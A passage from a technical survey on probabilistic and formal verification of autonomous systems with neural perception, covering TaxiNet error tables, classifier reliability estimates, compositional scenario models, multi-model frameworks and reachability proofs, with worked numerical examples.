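| Right turn at the first step | 0.2658 | 0.2370 |
| Another right turn at the second step | 0.0368 | 0.0181 |
| Heading failure by the second step | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |

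The check more than halves the failure probability, although it hardly affects the first mistake. Most of the gain comes from the second step, where the check removes many of the images that make the aircraft turn the wrong way when it is already off course.

This safety comes with interruptions. If each new photograph had the same 17.9% chance of failing the check, independently of the last, three failures in a row would occur at about 0.6% of control steps, and five in a row at about 1 in 5,500. The model assumes this and uses one pass rate for all positions and headings. In practice, low sun or a dirty lens would probably spoil several photographs in a row, so the pilot might have to take over more often than the model predicts.

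Later work uses the same kind of table in other ways. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) combines TaxiNet's heading probabilities with a safety monitor that tracks the sequence of estimates instead of evaluating each image separately. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network outputs a set of states the system might be in, and a shield limits the controller to actions it permits for that set. The table then needs a probability for every possible set. TaxiNet's five positions and three headings make 15 states and 32,768 possible sets, though most of these sets would probably never occur.

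### What the model checker found

For longer runs, Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that computes the probability that a model satisfies a precisely stated property. They computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a chosen number of steps, and the probability that it exceeds the heading limit. The run-time check lowered both probabilities, and the probability of handing over to the pilot was very small. A 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

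Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short run sufficient because a separate planner divides the route into segments, and the system only steers from one waypoint to the next. The risk still accumulates over a journey. Without the check, a journey of ten two-step segments, each starting centred and straight, would have a 9% chance of at least one heading failure.

The 9% figure is a poor forecast for a real aircraft because the model is so coarse that two wrong turns are enough to cause a failure. A real controller would make many small corrections in the same distance. Boeing cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities, since its system was at an early stage. It wanted to know whether a more accurate network would make the aircraft safer and how much the run-time check contributed to safety. After seeing the confusion matrices, it began retraining TaxiNet. The calculation is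 more useful for comparing two versions of the system than for certifying a failure rate, because many of the model's simplifications affect both versions in the same way.

### Measuring a classifier cell by cell

An error table depends on the images the testers happened to collect. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a measurement that also accounts for how the classifier treats inputs close to the test images and how often each kind of input occurs in use.

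They divide the space of possible inputs into m small cells. For each cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in real use falls there. The probability of mislabelling a random input is the weighted sum

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Suppose three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs, and the classifier mislabels 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the inputs in them, respectively. Then λ is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0132. The rarest cell accounts for about three-quarters of the errors. An unweighted average of the three error rates would give 0.07, more than five times the correct value.

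To estimate λᵢ, testers generate many slightly different inputs within the cell and count the classifier's wrong answers. Nobody has labelled these inputs, so Dong and colleagues infer the right answers from the observation that real images of different things always differ by some minimum amount. If the cells are smaller than that, everything in a cell has the same true label, and one labelled example establishes it. If a cell turns out to contain examples with different labels, they assume the classifier is always wrong in that cell. If it contains no examples, they use the label that the classifier gives most often there.

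Dong and colleagues first tried this on a problem posed by Siemens, in which points in a square can stand for red and green traffic lights. With 62,500 cells, they estimated that the classifier mislabels 0.49% of inputs. It had mislabelled 1.8% of ordinary test points. They see the lower figure as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test points represent real use, both figures estimate the same probability and should not differ almost fourfold.

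The cells without examples may be part of the explanation. The classifier's own majority vote determines which label counts as correct in these cells, so if the classifier is consistently wrong in one, the cell's estimated error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the vote is a strong assumption in regions where the classifier does very badly.

Their margin of error also looks too narrow. They give 0.4899% as an upper bound at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives the published bound only if the figure they list as the variance, 0.000004, is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

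### From a square to real images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. Dong and colleagues also studied a simulated underwater vehicle whose camera images contain 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. Splitting the range of each value into just two parts would produce 2^196,608 cells, a number with about 59,000 digits.

They therefore use a second neural network to compress each image into eight numbers, and estimate from these how common each kind of image is. Then they test the classifier on small variations of each image in a random sample, and combine the results in a weighted average. They still have to run the tests on full-size images. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method that tested only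 the most frequently used cells. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each cell took 6.74 seconds, so testing the 23,000 cells one after another would take about 43 hours.

The estimated error rate was 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test images. For a collection of handwritten digits, the estimate was 3.7% and the test error was 2.4%. Both classifiers were evidently less reliable on slightly altered images than on the originals. Whether that matters in use depends on the alterations. The method spreads them evenly over each cell, but changes in lighting or weather may not be distributed that way.

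In the underwater study, the vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers include images altered to make the network misclassify them. Adversarial training made the underwater classifier more reliable by their measure. They repeated the comparison with a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut that robot's average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

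Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to a system failure, to connect the classifier's errors to failures of the whole vehicle. In one branch, a mislabelled object leads to erratic navigation and then to the vehicle coming too close to a pipeline or cable. A standard fault tree does not track how the system changes over time, so it cannot represent a controller that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The Markov chain for TaxiNet can, but it requires a separate rate for each wrong answer the network can give, which a single overall error rate does not provide. Dong and colleagues say that their method can also estimate different kinds of misclassification separately, such as a red light read as green.

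Dong and colleagues also offer their component estimates as a source for the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

### Assumptions, and intervals in place of single numbers

The TaxiNet calculation uses one error table for both bright and dark images, and the table goes out of date if the aircraft starts taking different kinds of images. The model also treats the error in each reading as independent of the last. A real aircraft takes its next photograph moments later in almost the same light, so one misreading may well follow another.

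Treating errors in position and heading as independent is another simplification that matters in the two-step example. If TaxiNet also got the position wrong on every image where it misjudged a right heading, the probability of the second wrong turn would rise from 0.0368 to 0.107, and the failure probability would almost triple. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that testers can avoid this assumption by making one table for position and heading together, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does. That table has many more cells, so the same set of images leaves fewer in each.

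Even if all these assumptions hold, the probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace single numbers with intervals. With 211 errors in 1,972 images, the 95% interval for reading a right heading as left runs from about 0.093 to 0.121. For reading a straight heading as left, it runs from 0.293 to 0.315. If the position probabilities stay fixed, the two-step failure probability is about 0.008 when both heading probabilities are at the low end of their intervals and about 0.011 when both are at the high end.

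A program called FACT computed intervals for the whole system over three steps, one more than in the earlier example. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the failure probabilities were a few per cent at most, and the intervals were narrower with the run-time check. Longer runs took too much computing time.

FACT's intervals leave out any error that never appeared in the test data. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right headings, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. But by the rule for failure-free trials, 2,101 images without the error show only that it occurs less than about once in 700 images, at 95% confidence, which is a weak basis for ruling out a route to failure.

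Intervals of this kind also miss errors that come from sorting continuous measurements into classes. An aircraft 1.7 metres to the right of the centre line and one 4.7 metres to the right share a row of the position table, but TaxiNet may misread them at very different rates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, estimate how the error rate changes within each class and widen the intervals to allow for this variation. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the system's safety. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the YOLO11 object detector. Simpler models overstated the system's safety in these tests, but theirs did not.

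Wider intervals can also cover some differences between where engineers collected the data and where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the worst failure probability that the intervals allow, then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely the true error rates there are to fall inside the intervals. An engineer might learn, for example, that the system is at least 95% safe if the intervals contain the true error rates, and that there is a 90% probability that they do in the new environment. Widening the intervals raises the 90% figure but lowers the 95% figure.

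## The case for combining several models

The TaxiNet calculation used one error table for every photograph and one Markov chain for the whole run, but few systems are that uniform. The light can change along a taxiway, and a robot may need one kind of model for the timing of its arm and another for its planner's choices. Researchers can instead build a small model for each part of a system, or for each stretch of its operation, and feed the results of one into another. Engineers can then check each model separately and rebuild only the affected one when something changes. The choice of what to pass between models matters a lot, because anything left out at that point will also be missing from the final estimate.

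### Programs built from modules

The idea is decades older than today's learned components. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) observed that a program with known faults can still serve people reliably if their requests never reach the faulty parts. The reliability of the service therefore depends on how reliable each module is and how often people use that module. *Reliability of Module Based Software System* (2007) credits Cheung as the first to express a system's reliability in terms of its components' reliabilities.

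Suppose every request passes through an input module that works 99.9% of the time, and then goes either to a search module that works 99.99% of the time or to a reporting module that works 98% of the time. For someone who asks for a report in 5% of requests, the reliability is

0.999 × (0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.9979.

The program's reliability is 0.9890 for someone who asks for a report half the time. This second person sees more than five times as many failures as the first.

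In larger programs, control passes from module i to module j with probability pᵢⱼ, and module i works with probability Rᵢ. The reliability of one path through the program is the product of these numbers along it, and the program's reliability is the sum over all paths. A program with loops has infinitely many paths, but matrix algebra still gives the sum. If Q is the matrix with entries Rᵢpᵢⱼ, then (I − Q)⁻¹ equals I + Q + Q² + …, which covers paths of every length.

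This scheme gives each module one fixed reliability, which suits learned components poorly because their error rates can change with the lighting. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) extends Palladio, an established system for describing component-based software and predicting its reliability, so that an AI component's chance of making a wrong prediction depends on factors such as image brightness and contrast. Designers can use the extended version to compare safeguards, such as running several versions of a component side by side, before building anything.

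In a case study of automated driving, Scheerer checked that the predictions met a set of plausibility conditions. A more general version of the approach, for systems that adapt while they run, gave the same results as specialised simulators in two further case studies. This agreement is a useful check on the calculations but a weaker check on the forecasts, because a simulator is also a model.

### Joining scenarios in time

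A reliability figure for each part, even one adjusted for the light, leaves out the state the system is in when one part hands over to the next. For example, an aircraft may get through a dark stretch of taxiway but leave it near the edge and pointing the wrong way. Christopher Watson, Rajeev Alur, Corina Păsăreanu and their colleagues include this information in the method they describe in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They treat each scenario as one environmental condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, build a Markov chain for it, and reduce the chain to a matrix A and a vector b. The matrix gives the probability of ending the scenario in each working state from each possible starting state, and the vector gives the probability of failing during the scenario.

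The paper illustrates this with two abstract states. To make them concrete, let state 1 be an aircraft that has drifted and state 2 one that is centred:

| State at the start | Ends drifted | Ends centred | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Centred | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first two columns of numbers are A and the last is b. If the aircraft is equally likely to start in either state, it fails during the scenario with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. It survives and ends up drifted with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and survives and ends up centred with probability 0.45.

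If the same scenario happens again, it adds 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.125 to the probability of failure, so the aircraft fails at some point in the two scenarios with probability 0.275.

The two summaries also combine into one, which works for any start. If the first scenario has the summary (A₁, b₁) and the second has (A₂, b₂), the pair has the summary

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The formula for b accounts for failure in the first scenario and for failure in the second after the aircraft survives the first in some state. In the example, b becomes 0.34 for a drifted start and 0.21 for a centred one, which again average 0.275. Once the summaries exist, a long route takes little more work to analyse than a short one.

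Engineers can also start from a tolerable failure probability and calculate how often drifted starts can occur. To keep the failure probability over both scenarios at or below 0.25, the chance x of a drifted start must satisfy 0.34x + 0.21(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, so x can be at most about 0.31. This limit could become a requirement for whoever designs the previous part of the journey.

### When nobody knows the order

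The method so far needs a known sequence of scenarios. An aircraft that taxis past lit terminals and unlit fields could meet bright and dark stretches in any order. For such cases, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that works with a condition on the possible starts and a number ε. Every scenario has to pass two tests. From any start that meets the condition, the probability of failing during the scenario must be at most ε. And the systems that survive must again meet the condition, so that the next scenario can begin from there. If all scenarios pass, then after any k of them in any order, the probability of failure is at most

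1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the two-state example, suppose the condition is that the probability that the aircraft has drifted is at most 0.5. The worst permitted start is a probability of exactly 0.5, which gives a failure probability of 0.15. Of the aircraft that survive from that start, 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%, have drifted, so the condition still holds. With ε = 0.15, the bound for two scenarios is 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775, slightly above the exact value of 0.275. The bound is higher because the rule assumes the worst permitted start each time, but the aircraft is slightly less likely to have drifted at the start of the second scenario than at the start of the first.

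The paper's own version of the example has a looser starting condition, allowing either state a probability of up to 0.7, but mistakenly keeps 0.15 as the bound for one scenario. An aircraft that has drifted with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 in one scenario. Over two scenarios it fails with probability 0.301, which exceeds the bound of 0.2775 that the rule gives when ε is 0.15. The correct ε is 0.17, which gives a bound of 0.311 for two scenarios. The mistake does not affect the proof of the rule.

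To find a suitable condition for a real system, Watson and colleagues pick a value of ε and take all the starts from which no scenario exceeds it. A solver then checks whether the survivors of every scenario stay in that set. If any do not, the search restarts with a higher ε.

### TaxiNet in the light and in the dark

Watson and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aircraft. They divided Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and built an error table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Each scenario had 20 steps, all in the same kind of light. For comparison, they modelled a pooled condition in which the light at each step was drawn at random, in the proportions found in Boeing's images.

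The results are failure probabilities over two scenarios, or 40 steps, for three sets of starting conditions. In the nominal case, the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. In the second case, it starts in one of the three middle bands of the taxiway with a probability of at least 0.9, but may point in any direction. In the third, it starts in the band furthest to the right. The remaining probability, up to 0.1, is assigned to the starting states most likely to lead to failure.

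| Light | Nominal start | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

From the nominal start, the pooled model gives a failure probability of 0.307, about ten times the figure for bright light and slightly more than half the figure for darkness. The pooled model allows the light to change between one photograph and the next, a condition no aircraft encounters. At an airport where 95% of runs are entirely bright and 5% entirely dark, combining the separate results gives a failure probability of no more than 0.056. The pooled table cannot be reweighted for the airport's mix of runs because it has already mixed the two conditions.

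The order of the scenarios also matters, especially for an aircraft that starts near the centre but may be pointing sideways. Its probability of failure is 0.371 if the bright stretch comes first and 0.570 if the dark stretch does, probably because the aircraft can straighten up in good light before it reaches the dark stretch. Using one fixed failure rate for bright stretches and another for dark ones would miss this effect, because the total would be the same in either order.

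The rule for unknown orders gives much weaker results. Watson and colleagues found a condition that works for both kinds of light with ε = 0.306, so the bound on the probability of failure is 0.518 after two scenarios and 0.839 after five. Some nominal starts do not meet the condition, since an aircraft can start nominally and fail with probability 0.551 in two dark scenarios. For an airport with bright light only, ε can be as low as 0.01 from suitable starts, and the bound reaches 0.5 only after 69 scenarios.

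Watson and colleagues advise treating the high failure probabilities with some skepticism. Their model, like the earlier TaxiNet model, is coarse and more useful for comparisons than for forecasts.

### A race car with a weak left turn

Their second system is a simulated F1Tenth car, a small autonomous racing car that navigates with a laser scanner. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 distance readings. Each scenario is a section of track that is straight, turns left, or turns right. The car fails if it hits the edge or does not finish the section within 30 steps.

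| Four pieces of track | Nominal start | Near the centre | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left, left | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
| Right, right, right, right | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| All straight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.203 |

On these figures the car could run on a clockwise loop but not yet on an anticlockwise one. The fourth track has only one left turn, yet from the nominal start it has a higher failure probability than four left turns in a row. Someone with only a single failure rate for each type of track would have missed this. Four left turns have a failure probability of 0.338, or about 0.10 per turn. The fourth track differs from the last only in ending with a left turn instead of a right, so its failure probability should be roughly 0.15, but it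 is actually 0.514.

The car's position when it reaches the left turn probably explains this. Cars that start on the right-hand side do very badly on left turns, and a right turn followed by two straights may leave the car on that side. The failure probability on this track is almost the same for all three starting positions, which also suggests that the first pieces of track determine where the car ends up. The matrix A accounts for that position, unlike a single failure rate.

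For an unknown track made of all three pieces, the rule requires an ε of at least 0.74, which gives a bound of 0.93 after only two pieces. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the bound after four pieces is 0.43. That is still twice the worst result in the table for the two such tracks with turns. On straight track alone, the model gives a failure probability of zero for any length.

That zero should be interpreted with caution, because the error table comes from 1,000 simulated readings for each state, and the model again assigns zero probability to any error absent from the sample. The model also assumes that the car can always identify which piece of track it is on.

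The joins between scenarios also cause inaccuracy when researchers simulate the scenarios. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) combined estimates from separate simulations and compared them with estimates from simulating the whole route. Most were close, but one was off by 0.116 because a scenario simulated alone started from different states than it did in the whole route.

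### Models of different kinds

The models in the examples so far all have the same form and list of states, so their summaries can be multiplied. Models of different parts of a system seldom match this closely. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hospital that has to close a lift for repairs. To work out the risk to patients, its planners need a map of the routes between wards, a description of each ward's work, records of past demand, and a learned model of what happens to patients whose operations are postponed. Bencomo and colleagues regard learned components as the hardest to fit in, because they are black boxes and provide no simplified description that engineers could combine with others. One remedy they mention is to represent the component with a confusion matrix, as in the TaxiNet studies.

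*Verification of Multi-Model Stochastic Systems* (Calinescu, Gerasimou and Getir Yaman, 2026) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for analysing collections of different types of model that depend on one another. Existing tools for probabilistic model checking can handle many types of model, but not such collections. ULTIMATE accepts models with discrete or continuous time, models in which a system chooses its actions, and models in which the system cannot observe its true state. It can also use statistical inference to draw on data and expert knowledge about the system.

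Assessing a robot that helps a person get dressed takes more than one type of model. The robot has to pick up the garment within 90 seconds, which requires a model with continuous time. A second model gives the accuracy of a monitor. Both results go into a third model, which represents the robot's decisions.

The first number is easy to calculate for a simple version of the task. The figures here and in the rest of the dressing example are invented. Suppose an attempt to pick up the garment takes 20 seconds on average, and ends at a constant rate of 0.05 per second. The robot gets hold of the garment in 80% of attempts, misses and tries again in 15%, and knocks it out of reach in 5%. It therefore succeeds at a rate of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 per second and fails for good at a rate of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per second. The probability of success within T seconds is

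0.04 / 0.0425 × (1 − e^(−0.0425T)).

The first factor is the share of cases that end well if the robot has unlimited time, which is 0.941. The second is the probability that a case is settled within the time limit T, which is 0.978 for a limit of 90 seconds. Their product is 0.921. With a limit of 60 seconds, the product would be 0.868.

The third model is a Markov decision process, which resembles a Markov chain except that the system chooses among actions in some states. The aim is to find the choices that make success most likely. Suppose the monitor checks whether the person is comfortable and is right 97% of the time. Once the robot has the garment, it can either rely on the monitor or call a carer. If it relies on the monitor, dressing succeeds when the monitor is right and the arm then completes its movement, which it does 98% of the time. If it calls a carer, dressing succeeds 94%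 of the time, whatever the monitor reports.

Relying on the monitor succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951, so it is the better choice. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.921 × 0.951 = 0.875. The best choice changes if the monitor's accuracy falls below about 0.959. At an accuracy of 0.95, for example, relying on the monitor would succeed with probability 0.931, and the robot should call the carer instead. A small error in the second model can therefore change the choice that results from the third.

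### Models that depend on each other

A dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow from each model to every model that uses its result. If the arrows form no loops, the models can be analyzed in an order where each comes after the models whose results it uses. For the dressing robot, the pick-up model and the monitor model can come in either order, and the decision model comes last.

Sometimes the arrows form a circle. Suppose the arm completes a movement without stopping 90% of the time when the monitor has read the person correctly, but 50% of the time when it has not. Suppose also that the monitor is right 90% of the time after an uninterrupted movement, but 60% of the time after a stop, perhaps because the person has shifted. Neither model can come first. The way round this is to leave the borrowed number in each model as an unknown, which turns each model into an equation. With p for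 the probability of an uninterrupted movement and q for the monitor's accuracy,

p = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q,

q = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = 0.74 / 0.88 = 0.841, and q is then 0.852. Analysts can also start with a guess and repeat the calculation. A guess of q = 1 gives p = 0.9, then q = 0.87, then p = 0.848, and the values soon settle at the same solution. After solving the circle, analysts can treat its models as a single model in the order.

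These equations describe the system once it has reached a steady state. If dressing takes only three movements and the monitor's accuracy starts well below 0.852, the robot may finish before the solution applies.

Other circular dependencies have more than one solution. For example, three sensors might decide by majority vote and be calibrated against the result, so that each sensor is right exactly as often as the vote. If each sensor is right with probability p, then p = 3p² − 2p³, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1. Repeated substitution approaches 1 from a starting guess of 0.6 and 0 from a guess of 0.4. To tell which solution describes the real sensors, engineers also have to know how well the sensors worked at the start.

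A circle of models that depend on each other can also have no solution. If each model's result is a probability that changes continuously with its inputs from the other models, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution. Decision models can break the continuity condition, because the best action may change abruptly. Suppose the dressing robot's monitor has an accuracy of 0.97 when a carer is present to keep the person still, and 0.95 otherwise. If the accuracy is 0.97, the robot should rely on the monitor and not call the carer, but this lowers the accuracy to 0.95. The robot should then call the carer, which raises the accuracy back to 0.97. The two models agree only if the robot calls the carer at random in about 46% of cases.

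Calinescu and colleagues first circulated their work in March 2025, and it appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. They report that case studies and experiments confirmed that the framework is general and effective. This evidence is about how the models are analysed. The rates and probabilities in the models still have to come from tests of the arm, the monitor and the person's behaviour, and any mistakes in them carry over into the joint analysis.

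### What a single number leaves out

When one model passes another a single probability, it leaves out what that probability depends on. Suppose someone can get hurt only if the robot's arm snags the garment and the monitor also misses the person's discomfort. Each of these happens 1% of the time in good light and 19% of the time in poor light. If half of all sessions take place in each kind of light, each probability averages 10%, and multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance of harm. The correct probability is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², or 1.8%, because poor light makes both problems likely in the same sessions.

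The error can also be on the safe side. For a task that needs both parts to work, multiplying the averages gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, slightly below the true figure of 0.818. Engineers who suspect that lighting affects both parts can analyse the whole set of models separately for each lighting condition and then average the results, as Watson and colleagues do for bright and dark taxiways. But they have to know which shared cause to look for.

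For learned components, the shared cause may be the training data. Du (2025), in *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models*, considers learned models that engineers use to predict how a product will behave. Models trained on the same examples may make related errors, and this relationship does not appear in separate error figures for each model. Du joins the separate error distributions with a copula, a function that describes how strongly several quantities tend to vary together, then converts the errors into independent variables that standard methods of reliability analysis can handle. The framework is theoretical and takes the joint distribution of the errors as given. To measure that distribution for the dressing robot, testers would have to record the arm and the monitor in the same sessions, because they cannot tell from separate tests whether the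 two go wrong together.

A single number also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. If the monitor's accuracy of 0.97 comes from 97 correct readings out of 100, its 95% interval runs from about 0.915 to 0.99. The accuracy threshold for calling a carer, 0.959, lies well inside that interval, so 100 readings are too few to settle what the robot should do. A decision model given only the number 0.97 would recommend relying on the monitor, with no indication that the recommendation is uncertain.

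*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) builds models whose range of possible outputs covers the behaviour of the real component. The paper proves that this coverage still holds when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Its example is a car's braking system with widely varying friction. The engineers combined separate models of pressure and friction into one that kept the guarantee, and they did not have to restart the modelling after late changes to the hardware and software.

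The combined range is wider than it needs to be because the method ignores correlations between components. It allows for every component being at its worst at the same time, even where that cannot happen. The paper leaves the use of correlations to future work. The range also shows only what could happen and, without further information, does not give the probability of a failure.

### Conditions that occur together

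Scenario summaries cover bright and dark stretches in any order, but only one condition applies at a time. A system that works well enough in rain and in darkness may still fail when it is both dark and raining. For example, raindrops on the lens might have little effect by day but scatter the light from every lamp at night.

Overall error rates for each condition are of very little use for estimating the error rate when conditions occur together. Suppose a network misreads 40 of 1,000 images taken in the dark, or 4%, and 50 of the 1,000 show rain. The error rate on those 50 images could be anywhere from zero to 80%, because they could include none of the errors or all 40. Good results on images of rain in daylight do not narrow this range, because none of those images were taken in the dark.

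The direct solution is to build a separate table for each combination of conditions, but the number of tables grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. If each table needed 500 labelled images for each of TaxiNet's 15 states, the tables would require about 7.7 million images, and the rarest combinations would be the hardest to photograph. Intermediate conditions such as dusk would still lack a table. Watson and colleagues assume that conditions change in distinct jumps and leave gradual changes to future work.

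Developers can also keep the system out of combinations of conditions they have not tested. Watson and colleagues similarly suggest restricting the race car to tracks without left turns. An airport could leave the steering to the pilot on wet nights, provided that there is a person or a reliable sensor to determine when a night counts as wet.

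## The case for proving worst-case bounds

A calculated probability of failure depends on the error rates that engineers put into the model, and those rates can be wrong. The first TaxiNet models, for example, gave zero probability to any error that did not occur on the test images. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, try to avoid this dependence by showing that a system stays safe for every behaviour within stated limits, regardless of how likely each behaviour is.

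Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that engineers can measure how often sensors and processors fail, but have no such statistics for implementation mistakes. Pinto also distinguishes random variation, such as sensor noise, from lack of knowledge, which a probability distribution may describe poorly.

### How wrong a position estimate can be

Proofs about large systems usually rely on contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs hold. Engineers prove each component's guarantee separately, then check that the contracts are compatible. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

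Take a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide. When centred, it has L = 0.9 metres of room on each side. Let x be its distance to the right of the centre. At each step, a camera and a network estimate x with some error e, and the controller moves the car back by a fraction k of the estimate. Wind pushes the car sideways by w, which is never more than W in either direction. The next position is

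x − k(x + e) + w = (1 − k)x − ke + w.

Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. If the car is in its lane now, its next distance from the centre is at most (1 − k)L + kε + W. The car is still in its lane if this is no more than L, which gives

ε ≤ L − W/k.

With k = 0.5 and W = 0.1 metres, the tolerance is 0.7 metres. The same argument applies at every later step, so a car that starts in its lane stays there however long it drives. The tolerance cannot be any larger. If the car is 0.9 metres to the right and the estimate is 0.8 metres too low, the controller corrects by only 5 centimetres, and a 10-centimetre push then moves the car over the line.

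The controller's contract therefore assumes an error of at most 0.7 metres and guarantees that the car stays in its lane. The perception contract guarantees that error limit and might assume daylight and visible lane markings. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) gives two conditions for such contracts to fit together. The components' guarantees must jointly imply the guarantee for the whole system, and each component's assumptions must follow from the system's assumptions and the other components' guarantees. Engineers can then replace the network without redoing the proof about the controller, if the new network meets the same error limit.

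Proving that a network does meet the bound is much harder. Even if the largest error in 1,000 test photographs is 0.5 metres, the next photograph could produce an error of 0.8 metres. Ruling that out would require a definition, in terms of pixels, of every image the camera could take from each position in the lane, and nobody knows how to write one.

### Computing every reachable state

Proving safety is easier when a neural controller receives a few numbers instead of an image. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, computes a larger set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach in one step, and then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe from every starting point. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets also contain states the system can never reach.

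These extra states build up quickly. Suppose the car is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres to the right, with perfect estimates and no wind. The controller halves the distance, so the car will next be between 0.2 and 0.3 metres to the right. A tool that bounds the position and the correction separately has to combine any position between 0.4 and 0.6 metres with any correction between 0.2 and 0.3 metres. Its result runs from 0.1 to 0.4 metres, which is three times as wide as the true range, and after a second step its result is nine times as wide as the true range.

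Large networks make worst-case bounds even harder to prove. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak) reports that the networks in a 2023 competition for verification tools generally had only a few dozen neurons and at most six layers.

### Replacing the camera with a generative model

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) made image inputs manageable by training a second network to generate the images. Their example was a Cessna taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator, with camera images reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images taken from the same state. They joined the generator to the controller to form a combined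 network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

The generator had four hidden layers of 256 units each, small enough for existing tools. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading is close enough to straight. If that heading is within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

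The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much the proof leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. However, all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the measurement gives no information about other places or weather.

Cai and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of unreachable states in the computed sets. They analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion together, so each correction stayed linked to the position that caused it. They also treated several control steps as one large network. The computed region in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

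They then studied a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle, using 32 × 32 pixel images and 10,000 cells of distance and speed. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even one in which the car was almost 60 metres away and barely moving. Such a car travels less than 2 centimetres in a 0.05-second step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long, and rounding up to whole cells adds the next cell to the set the car might reach. Over many steps, the rounding extends that set to the obstacle. Analysing three steps at a time helped but left 39% of the cells undecided.

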